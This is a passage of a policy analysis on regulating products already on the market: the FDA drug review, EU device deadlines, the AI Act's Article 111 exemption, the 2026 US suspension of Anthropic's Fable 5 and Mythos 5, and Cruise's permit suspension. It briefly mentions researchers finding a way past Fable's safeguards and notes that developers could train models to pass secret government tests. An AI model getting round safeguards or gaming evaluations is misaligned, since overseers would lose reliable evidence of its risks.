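Manufacturers cited their past success when they challenged the results. Upjohn argued that doctors' long experience supported Panalba, its popular combination of two antibiotics. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1970 because good sales were not scientific evidence. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that the FDA could withdraw an approval without a hearing if the manufacturer had no adequate studies to present. Without that ruling, the agency might have had to hold hundreds of hearings.

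The review was still slow, and patients kept taking drugs that the experts had already found ineffective. Public-health groups sued the FDA over the delay, and in 1972 a court ordered it to speed up. The review shows that a regulator can reopen thousands of approvals. How much it improved patients' health is unclear, because there was no comparison group and many of the failed drugs were useless rather than dangerous. Manufacturers whose drugs passed gained customers from those whose drugs failed, and companies with old products, which usually benefit from an exemption, had to defend them.

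### European deadlines that kept moving

The EU also decided to re-examine old medical devices, but it has repeatedly postponed the deadline. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal helped persuade the EU to adopt a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017. It gave older devices no permanent exemption, and most of those that had needed a certificate under the old rules had to get a new one.

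Private organisations called notified bodies assess these devices and issue the certificates. The regulation was meant to apply from May 2020, and old certificates were to expire by May 2024 at the latest. The EU first postponed the start by a year because of the pandemic, but the notified bodies still could not keep up. By October 2022 they had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates under the new regulation, while more than 20,000 old ones had yet to expire. Hospitals therefore risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

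In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024, sign an agreement with a notified body by that September, and avoid significant changes to the device's design or purpose. As a result, manufacturers could still sell some high-risk devices under the old rules in 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the regulation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader revision, including replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews.

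It is hard to say how much of this delay was avoidable. The pandemic disrupted plans, the EU was slow to authorise notified bodies, and some manufacturers may have waited because they expected an extension. Those that waited gained most, while companies that had paid early for new certificates gained no advantage from doing so. New devices had to meet the stricter rules from May 2021, which protected older products from competition. Patients kept access to familiar devices but had to rely on older and sometimes weaker evidence about them.

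The American drug review was slow, but the panels could use the same research to judge many similar products. The EU made each manufacturer go through a separate assessment without first making sure there were enough assessors. An AI regulator should compare the number of products with the number it can review before it announces a deadline. Suppose 400 hospital agents need new approval within two years and the regulator can assess 50 a year. It would still have 300 left after two years and would probably have to extend the deadline. If the agents were based on 20 models, the regulator could test those models first and then check only how each product used them.

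### How far the comparison with AI goes

Stavins expects exemptions to cause the most trouble when products last a long time and newer ones are much cleaner. AI systems are usually replaced sooner than power plants. A plant can run for 50 years, while the hospital agent has 12 months of service left, so an exemption has less time to do harm. But AI improves quickly, and if the next version is much safer, each extra month with the old one exposes patients to more avoidable harm. Nobody has measured how exemptions affect how long AI systems stay in use, and it would be a mistake to apply the 60% estimate for coal boilers to them.

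Developers can also fix many AI systems more cheaply than a utility can add a scrubber. If a system runs on the developer's own servers, one update can reach every customer the same day, which makes an exemption hard to justify. But retrofitting the hospital agent includes changing the software already running in each hospital, so a regulator should ask what that work would cost before assuming an update is cheap.

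Frequent updates make a modification trigger harder to use. To keep its exemption, a developer might postpone security fixes or split a major change into several small ones. The regulator could let developers fix faults without losing the exemption, and could count all changes since approval together.

The comparison with cars is closer when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and run it. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot replace the copies people already have. Strict rules for new models could make the old ones more attractive, as in Gruenspecht's study, and model files don't wear out as cars do. Most users will probably move to better models anyway, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has good reason to keep an old one. Regulators may have more success with rules for the hospitals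 and hosting companies that use a model, since they can find and inspect those, just as a government can charge higher fees when an owner registers a dirty car.

Customers can also keep using an old version after its developer has released a newer one. A hospital, for example, may prefer the version its staff are used to. A regulator can then learn little about what patients are exposed to from the age of the developer's newest model. A regulator that grants an exemption should ask hospitals which version they use and when they plan to replace it. It could also require the developer to help customers switch, so that a hospital does not keep a faulty version just because it cannot afford to replace it.

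## How the EU AI Act treats systems already on the market

The EU required most older medical devices to pass a new assessment eventually, though it repeatedly postponed the deadline. It has been more lenient with AI. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a private company may keep selling or using an existing high-risk system indefinitely, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised this article in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules.

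### Which systems get relief

The high-risk rules include requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Article 111 uses these dates as cut-offs and sets different terms for some other groups.

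| Already on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system in a listed area, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Either date above, depending on its type | Must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
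| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to mark its output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |

The preamble to the 2026 amendments calls the high-risk exemption a "grace period", but the exemption has no end date for private companies. According to the Act's original preamble, public authorities have a deadline because they are accountable to the public.

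The Commission had proposed giving older generative systems until February 2027 to mark their output, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The legislators set the deadline two months earlier. The third paragraph of *Article 111*, which the 2026 amendments did not change, sets the deadline for older general-purpose models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* lists as an open problem how this later deadline applies to a company that substantially modifies someone else's older model.

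The Act is also unclear about which of its provisions the high-risk exemption covers. Under Article 111, "this Regulation" applies to an older high-risk system only after a significant change. Read literally, that could even remove an authority's powers under Articles 79 and 82 over exempt systems that are dangerous. A court might well read the exemption more narrowly, because the preamble mentions only additional obligations, requirements and certification. In the meantime, an authority worried about an exempt system could use data-protection or product-safety law, which the Act leaves in force.

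### How one copy can shelter thousands

The exemption also covers copies that a developer sells after the cut-off. Recital 39 in the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the exemption to a whole "type and model" of system. If the developer lawfully supplied at least one copy before the cut-off, later copies are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A developer could therefore sell one copy on 1 December 2027 and thousands more under the exemption in 2029.

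Even a free copy might be enough, since the definition of supply in Osborne Clarke's text covers commercial distribution with or without payment. But CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a European research centre's paper in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, finds it unclear whether some private previews for selected customers count as placing a system on the market. Developers usually hope they don't, because a market release brings duties, but would want them to count just before a cut-off.

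The phrase "type and model" is easier to apply to manufactured goods, such as washing machines, than to software. A developer may run one hiring system on its own servers for every customer, with different settings for each, and Recital 39 doesn't explain what counts as a unit in that case. The recital is also inconsistent about small changes. It first protects later copies only if the design "remains unchanged", then requires full compliance only after a "significant change". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, and Article 111 refers to significant changes, so a minor bug fix should not end the exemption.

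### Why the EU postponed the rules

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them mainly because technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready, and starting anyway risked greatly increasing companies' costs. A developer that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, so without these standards, companies lacked the simplest way to show compliance.

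According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how developers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in preparation. The Commission also missed a February deadline for draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and published them on 19 May 2026, according to Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

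The Commission had wanted the rules to start once the standards and guidance were ready. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU's data-protection bodies worried a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, which was sensible because companies can plan for them and the standards bodies' timetable had already proved unreliable.

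The postponement also moved the cut-off for the exemption, by 16 months for hiring systems and by two years for AI in regulated products. This matters more than the delay because a hiring system released in October 2026, which would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable, may now never have to comply.

### Bans that apply whatever the release date

The exemption does not cover the practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibits, so the 2026 ban on "nudification", for example, applies to products already in use. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The EU published the ban on 24 July, and it took effect on 2 December.

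The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Developers may not supply a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it. Businesses and other organisations may not use any system to produce it, even one that is otherwise lawful. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The maximum for failing to mark AI-generated output is €15 million or 3%.

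A company that had released a general image generator in 2024 therefore had just over four months to add adequate safeguards. It might argue that the ban on developers applies to supplying a product, and that it supplied its product before the ban existed. This argument seems weak for an online service that still takes on customers, especially since, according to the preamble, developers should correct misuse they observe or others report. The argument is stronger for a company that published a model's files in 2025 and no longer distributes them, although a business that used those files to make prohibited images would still break the law.

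The short notice is easier to justify for this ban than for rules on hiring software. Legislators were responding to serious abuse that was already happening, and most developers could comply by adding safeguards rather than withdrawing their products. Enforcement may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

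### A recruitment system from 2027 to 2030

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III, and makes its first sale about two weeks before the cut-off.

| Date | Event | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2027 | A retailer buys the first copy | No, the rules have not started |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start | No, the system is exempt |
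| March 2028 | Forty more employers buy the same version | No, if these copies count as the same type and model |
| June 2028 | The developer retrains the system on the past year's applications | Probably not, unless the results change a lot |
| January 2029 | The developer replaces the underlying language model | Probably yes |
| September 2029 | A city council buys the system | Yes, if the new model already triggered the duties; otherwise probably from 2 August 2030 |

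The doubts in the later rows arise because Article 111 does not define "significant change". The Act's original preamble equates it with a substantial modification. The test for a substantial modification is hard to apply to exempt systems because it depends partly on which changes the developer foresaw in its original assessment, and developers of exempt systems never had to carry one out. It is also hard to judge how a change affects compliance with requirements the system never had to meet.

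The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, contains a more workable test. As CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. An authority could apply at least the last two criteria to a system that nobody has assessed.

CERRE discusses a very similar case, in which a company regularly retrains its hiring system on the latest 12 months of applications. It treats this as close to routine maintenance but notes that the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The developer of an assessed system can reduce the doubt by using the assessment to describe planned changes, but the developer of an exempt system may have no such document.

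The effect of the retraining should probably decide the matter. Suppose the system shortlisted 20% of applicants over 50 before the update. A drop to 19% would look routine, but if the rate fell to 12% for a similar group, the developer would struggle to argue that the risk was the same. The Act sets no threshold between these results, so the developer should at least compare the two versions before release and keep the figures.

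Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Replacing the underlying language model seems at least as important, particularly if it makes the rankings noticeably more or less accurate. CERRE leaves the question open because, for an assessed system, the answer depends on whether the developer had planned for the change. A minor new version that ranks test applicants almost identically might not count.

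If the change is significant, the developer has to comply in full, and Article 111 gives it no extra time. The Blue Guide lets companies reuse earlier tests for unchanged parts of a product, but this developer may have no suitable tests. It should therefore start compliance work well before it replaces the model. Employers that keep the old version would presumably remain exempt.

Selling the system to a new customer, such as a council, does not change its design, so the sale should not end the exemption by itself. But a system "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by August 2030 even if its design stays the same. The Act bases a system's intended purpose partly on the developer's instructions and sales materials, and a developer that sells directly to a council could hardly deny that it intends the council to use the system. It is less clear whether one such sale would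 impose the 2030 deadline on the copies that private employers use. The safest course for the developer would be to make every copy comply by then.

A customer can also end the exemption. In CERRE's example, a retailer adapts its hiring system to assess existing staff for promotion, adds attendance records and has it analyse video recordings. This would probably be a substantial modification, and the retailer would take on the developer's legal duties for the modified system. It is less clear whether the exemption would end if the retailer used the unmodified software to rank staff for promotion. The Act's original preamble refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111 itself mentions only design.

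The Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list which changes count as substantial and which don't. EU officials have already written similar guidance for older medical devices, with a flowchart for software changes, so they have a model to follow.

### Whether private systems should stay exempt

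Missing standards were a good reason to postpone the rules, because developers might otherwise have spent heavily on their own interpretations of the law and then had to redo the work. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data-protection bodies acknowledged that some of the reasons for delay might be "at least partially objective", though they worried about its effect on fundamental rights while AI was changing so fast. But missing standards do not justify exempting older systems permanently, since their developers can also follow the standards once they exist.

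Legal certainty is a better defence of the exemption. An employer that buys hiring software in 2026 knows that a new rule will not force it to replace the software in the middle of a recruitment campaign. The exemption also spares officials from checking many old systems at once. The shortage of outside assessors that delayed the medical-device rules is less of a concern for hiring software, because developers assess their own hiring systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may currently need an outside assessment.

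The exemption is also broader than the cost of retrofitting can justify. Reconstructing where an old system's training data came from may be very expensive. But having a person review its rankings costs about the same as it would for a new system, so Shavell's model gives no reason to exempt it from that duty. Article 111 does not distinguish between the two duties. According to Reed Smith, the data-protection bodies objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021.

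Critics had already warned that the postponement would encourage companies to release risky systems early. Recital 39 makes their warning more convincing, because one early sale can exempt many later ones. The advantage may not last long for a developer that needs to replace its underlying model every year, since a replacement will probably end the exemption. It will last longest for systems that developers have stopped improving, though these are not the systems that most deserve it.

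A developer may also avoid a useful improvement to stay exempt. Suppose full compliance would cost €600,000 and a more accurate model would bring in €400,000 of extra profit. The developer would keep the old model, even if the new one treated applicants more fairly. CERRE warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that companies are afraid to improve their systems. But a narrow definition would let a system change almost completely through small updates without losing its exemption. CERRE suggests that the Commission could consider periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial change, but acknowledges that these checks would add to companies' costs.

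If the hospital developer sold its agent in the EU before August 2028, the agent would probably be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules. Adding the safeguard would change the agent's design. CERRE describes the definition of substantial modification as "direction-neutral", so even a change that makes the agent safer might end the exemption. The possible loss of the exemption would give the developer a reason beyond the $20 million cost to resist the safeguard. The Blue Guide's test would preserve the exemption if the safeguard created no new risk. The Commission's guidelines should state that a developer can fix a safety fault without losing the exemption.

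The postponement was also unfair to companies that had prepared on time. A developer that spent money to be ready by August 2026 now competes with rivals that have not spent it and may never have to. The developer would have little chance of compensation, since EU courts rarely protect an expectation that legislation will stay the same. Its spending still has some value, because customers may prefer a compliant product and public authorities will eventually need one. But the next time the EU sets a deadline, other companies may decide to wait.

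A fixed end date would solve much of this. Legislators have already accepted 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Applying the same date to private employers would give them 32 months to comply after the hiring rules begin, and developers would gain much less from rushing out a single copy or keeping an outdated model.

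## Suspending a released AI model in an emergency

The EU gave companies with older AI systems years to adapt, and in many cases set no deadline. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a few hours to comply when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and most users waited until 1 July to get the public one back. No agency had approved either model, so there was no approval to withdraw, but many people were already using them.

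### From release to suspension

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful AI models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models the review covered, using classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities.

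The order also states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. This disclaimer limits only that section, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. A developer could easily misread the disclaimer as a promise that it needed nobody's permission.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the voluntary review existed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government,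 the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before the launch.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that it now needs an export licence, without making a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers. This letter, however, covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the requirement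 applied "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos access for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He kept the right to change the list "at any time".

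Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

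### The two accounts

Both sides trace the dispute to a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found it. The sides disagree about how dangerous it was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, has given the fullest account from the government's side. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the control. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials may also have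 acted on a concern, reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the letter covered that model too.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) also reports a different account of that Friday from a source at Anthropic, who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. Anthropic said publicly that it had received only verbal evidence and that the weakness was narrow. In its own tests, several less capable models already on the market produced the same results.

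Anthropic still built a new safeguard. By its own figures, this blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Both accounts of Friday may be partly accurate, because a company that considers a demand unreasonable can look to officials like one that refuses to cooperate. Anthropic has published its results on the danger itself, but the government has not published its own. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which explains very little. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but it consists largely of the company's tests of its own product,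 and officials may have had intelligence they could not share. The government can also argue that the safeguard had room for improvement, because Anthropic improved it within three weeks of the order.

### What the industry had relied on

The joint testing gave Anthropic little legal protection, since it was not an approval and Anthropic does not claim that anyone promised to leave Fable on the market. But it does make the officials' timing harder to defend. Asking for another two weeks of tests in May would have delayed a launch, while acting in June interrupted a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

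AI companies had a better reason to rely on three advisory opinions about cloud computing. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), the Commerce office that Kessler now heads, advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export rules, because the provider does not send the customer any software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

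The second opinion, from 2011, concerned "deemed exports". US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as exporting it to that person's home country. DeButts's (2014) summary explains that foreign staff could maintain a cloud provider's servers without this counting as an export of customers' data to them. The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the 2009 reasoning to people who use a finished program on an American server without downloading it.

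Fable users similarly send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, without ever receiving the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the industry had relied widely on the three opinions and that the bureau still had them on its website at the end of June. The 2009 opinion may help explain why a restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone, because a provider that officials have told not to worry about users' nationality has little reason to build a system for checking it.

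The bureau warned in 2009, however, that different facts might lead to different obligations. The applicant had described a provider that could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic runs the model itself and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. In 2014 the bureau added that a cloud service might involve exporting technology even if it did not involve exporting software. Companies could reasonably expect from these opinions that ordinary remote use needed no licence, but not that the bureau would ignore a model that gave foreign hackers technical help.

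### The legal grounds for the letter

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the bureau require a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence. The U.S. Code expressly provides for individual notices, so sending them is not controversial in itself.

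The main legal doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The export rules apply most easily to a model's weights, which ordinary users never receive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop tools for cyberattacks.

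Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to receiving it. Commerce could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But engineers can also sometimes work out a finished program's source code, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs.

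The regulation on military intelligence is also a poor basis for a worldwide order, because it covers particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter restricted foreigners of every nationality equally, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

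### Why Anthropic had so few procedural rights

Even a poorly explained export order is difficult to challenge, because section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency exercising these functions does not have to follow the Act's notice-and-comment process for new rules or give the written warning usually required before it withdraws a licence. Courts also cannot review its decisions under the Act for being arbitrary. The two exceptions refer to other sections of the export laws, which mainly concern penalties.

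The change-in-position doctrine comes from the part of the Act on judicial review. If that part had applied, the bureau would have had a hard time defending the letter, because Lutnick did not acknowledge the advisory opinions or discuss anyone's reliance on them. Anthropic probably could not have attacked the government's reasons the way the offshore wind developers did. It could have claimed that the order violated the Constitution or was entirely outside the department's powers, but the Supreme Court remarked in 2025 that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds.

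The exemption has a sensible purpose. If the department had to invite public comments before restricting a missile component, foreign buyers would stock up in the meantime. But this does not explain why the department should be free to give no reasons afterwards.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June and called its losses "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. In the suit, it claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the export statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)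 reported.

Legion's reliance on Fable was fairly weak, because the model had been available for only three days, Anthropic's contract could not bind the government, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion's more important complaint was that a federal agency could shut down a commercial service without giving evidence or a hearing. No court has ruled on that complaint, because Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Legion's own lawyers at Spencer Fane. An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful. Courts sometimes hear such a case anyway if the same dispute is likely to recur, but Legion would have had to show that it was likely to face another shutdown.

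### California's suspension of Cruise

California handled an emergency in 2023 under rules it had published in advance. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Less than three months earlier, another state agency had let the company charge for driverless rides in the city around the clock.

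The department cited grounds for suspending a permit that were listed in the regulations. It had concluded that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

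The department left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in force. It set no end date for the suspension of the other permits, but it told the company what steps would get them back. The regulations also allowed Cruise to demand a hearing.

Cruise still ended up much worse off than Anthropic. Two days after the suspension, it stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Published rules do not guarantee a mild result, nor should they. They did give Cruise a stated standard that it had failed to meet and a way to reapply for its permits. Competitors such as Waymo, which kept operating, could also see what to avoid. California admittedly had the easier task, because the danger had already injured someone and officials could describe it publicly without helping anyone repeat it.

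### Whether fair procedure changes behaviour

Fair procedure takes time, but it may improve compliance. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents in the 1980s about their dealings with the police and courts. People who considered the procedures fair were more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate, and people who regarded them as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law. Similarly, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance at Australian nursing homes improved more after inspections in which officials had treated the managers as trustworthy.

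Another Australian case resembles a regulator changing its mind. In the late 1990s the tax office disallowed deductions that about 40,000 people had claimed for investment schemes, in some cases years earlier. Most at first refused to pay. Kristina Murphy surveyed more than 2,000 of these investors and linked their resistance to a feeling that the tax office had treated them unfairly.

These studies show only correlations, and someone who dislikes a decision may call the procedure unfair for that reason alone. Experiments have had mixed results. When police in Queensland followed a deliberately fair and respectful script at random breath tests, drivers viewed the officers more favorably. A similar experiment in Scotland did not increase drivers' trust and left them less satisfied with the officers. In a 2017 review, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that researchers had not yet shown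 that fair treatment itself makes people obey the law.

None of this research concerned AI companies, which can hardly hide a public model from the government. Within five hours, Anthropic obeyed an order it considered unfair. Fair procedure probably matters more for getting help that officials cannot easily compel. The government learned of Fable's weakness because researchers at another company had looked for it and written a report. If such a report can lead to an unexplained worldwide shutdown, future researchers may hesitate to share theirs.

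Kessler seems to believe the threat of an order encourages cooperation. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request. The threat may well have influenced that decision, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

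### The dispute over the unpublished review framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It had still not released the framework by mid-October, according to a Lawfare article by the same author (Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*). Developers outside the process could not find out which models the framework covered.

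The Center, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the government now effectively licenses powerful models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after officials gave it what Axios called a green light in July. The Center warns that without public rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. It also cites the administration's other conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

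These facts show hostility towards Anthropic within the government, but not that it caused Lutnick's decision. The request to OpenAI also makes it less likely that officials were interested only in Anthropic, though Anthropic received an order with penalties rather than a request. Six days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other available models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Published answers would do more to settle the charge of favouritism than any statement about motives.

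Officials have good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. If they published their exact tests, attackers would learn which capabilities the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the sensitive details companies hand over could attract hackers. It also warns that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

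But these reasons apply only to the tests and the companies' secrets, not to deadlines, the name of the official who decides or the way a company can object. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing the level of computing power or capability at which the review begins. A developer would then know in advance whether officials expect to see its model, which is the minimum it needs to plan a launch.

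### What an emergency order needs

Officials who may act before a hearing must still hold one soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing authorities had suspended a trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing. But it found the procedure unconstitutional because nothing ensured a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone considered his objections. Legion's lawsuit ended similarly. The Fable case suggests five requirements that an emergency order can meet without being slowed down.

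The official should briefly state in writing the danger, the evidence, the legal power and why a milder measure would not work. Any details that could help an attacker should go only to the developer and a judge. Lutnick's letter contained no reasons, so Anthropic had to work out what to fix.

Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale for rating the severity of such weaknesses. It would score how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A government need not accept the industry's scale, but any scale that included the first criterion would have required officials to compare Fable with its competitors before acting.

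An emergency order should have a narrow scope. The letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the employees two weeks later and could have done so at once. Officials should also ask the developer how it would carry out the order, because a company that cannot tell foreigners from Americans will have to shut out everyone to comply with an order to exclude foreigners.

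An emergency order should expire, as the example of the hospital agent can show. Suppose a hospital reports that the agent has begun ordering the wrong drugs for entire wards, a much worse fault than the one in the regulator's tests. If the report is right, continued use will cause $2 million of harm a day. Suspending the agent would prevent that harm but cost the developer and the hospitals $200,000 a day. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the report is right exceeds 10% ($200,000 divided by $2 million).

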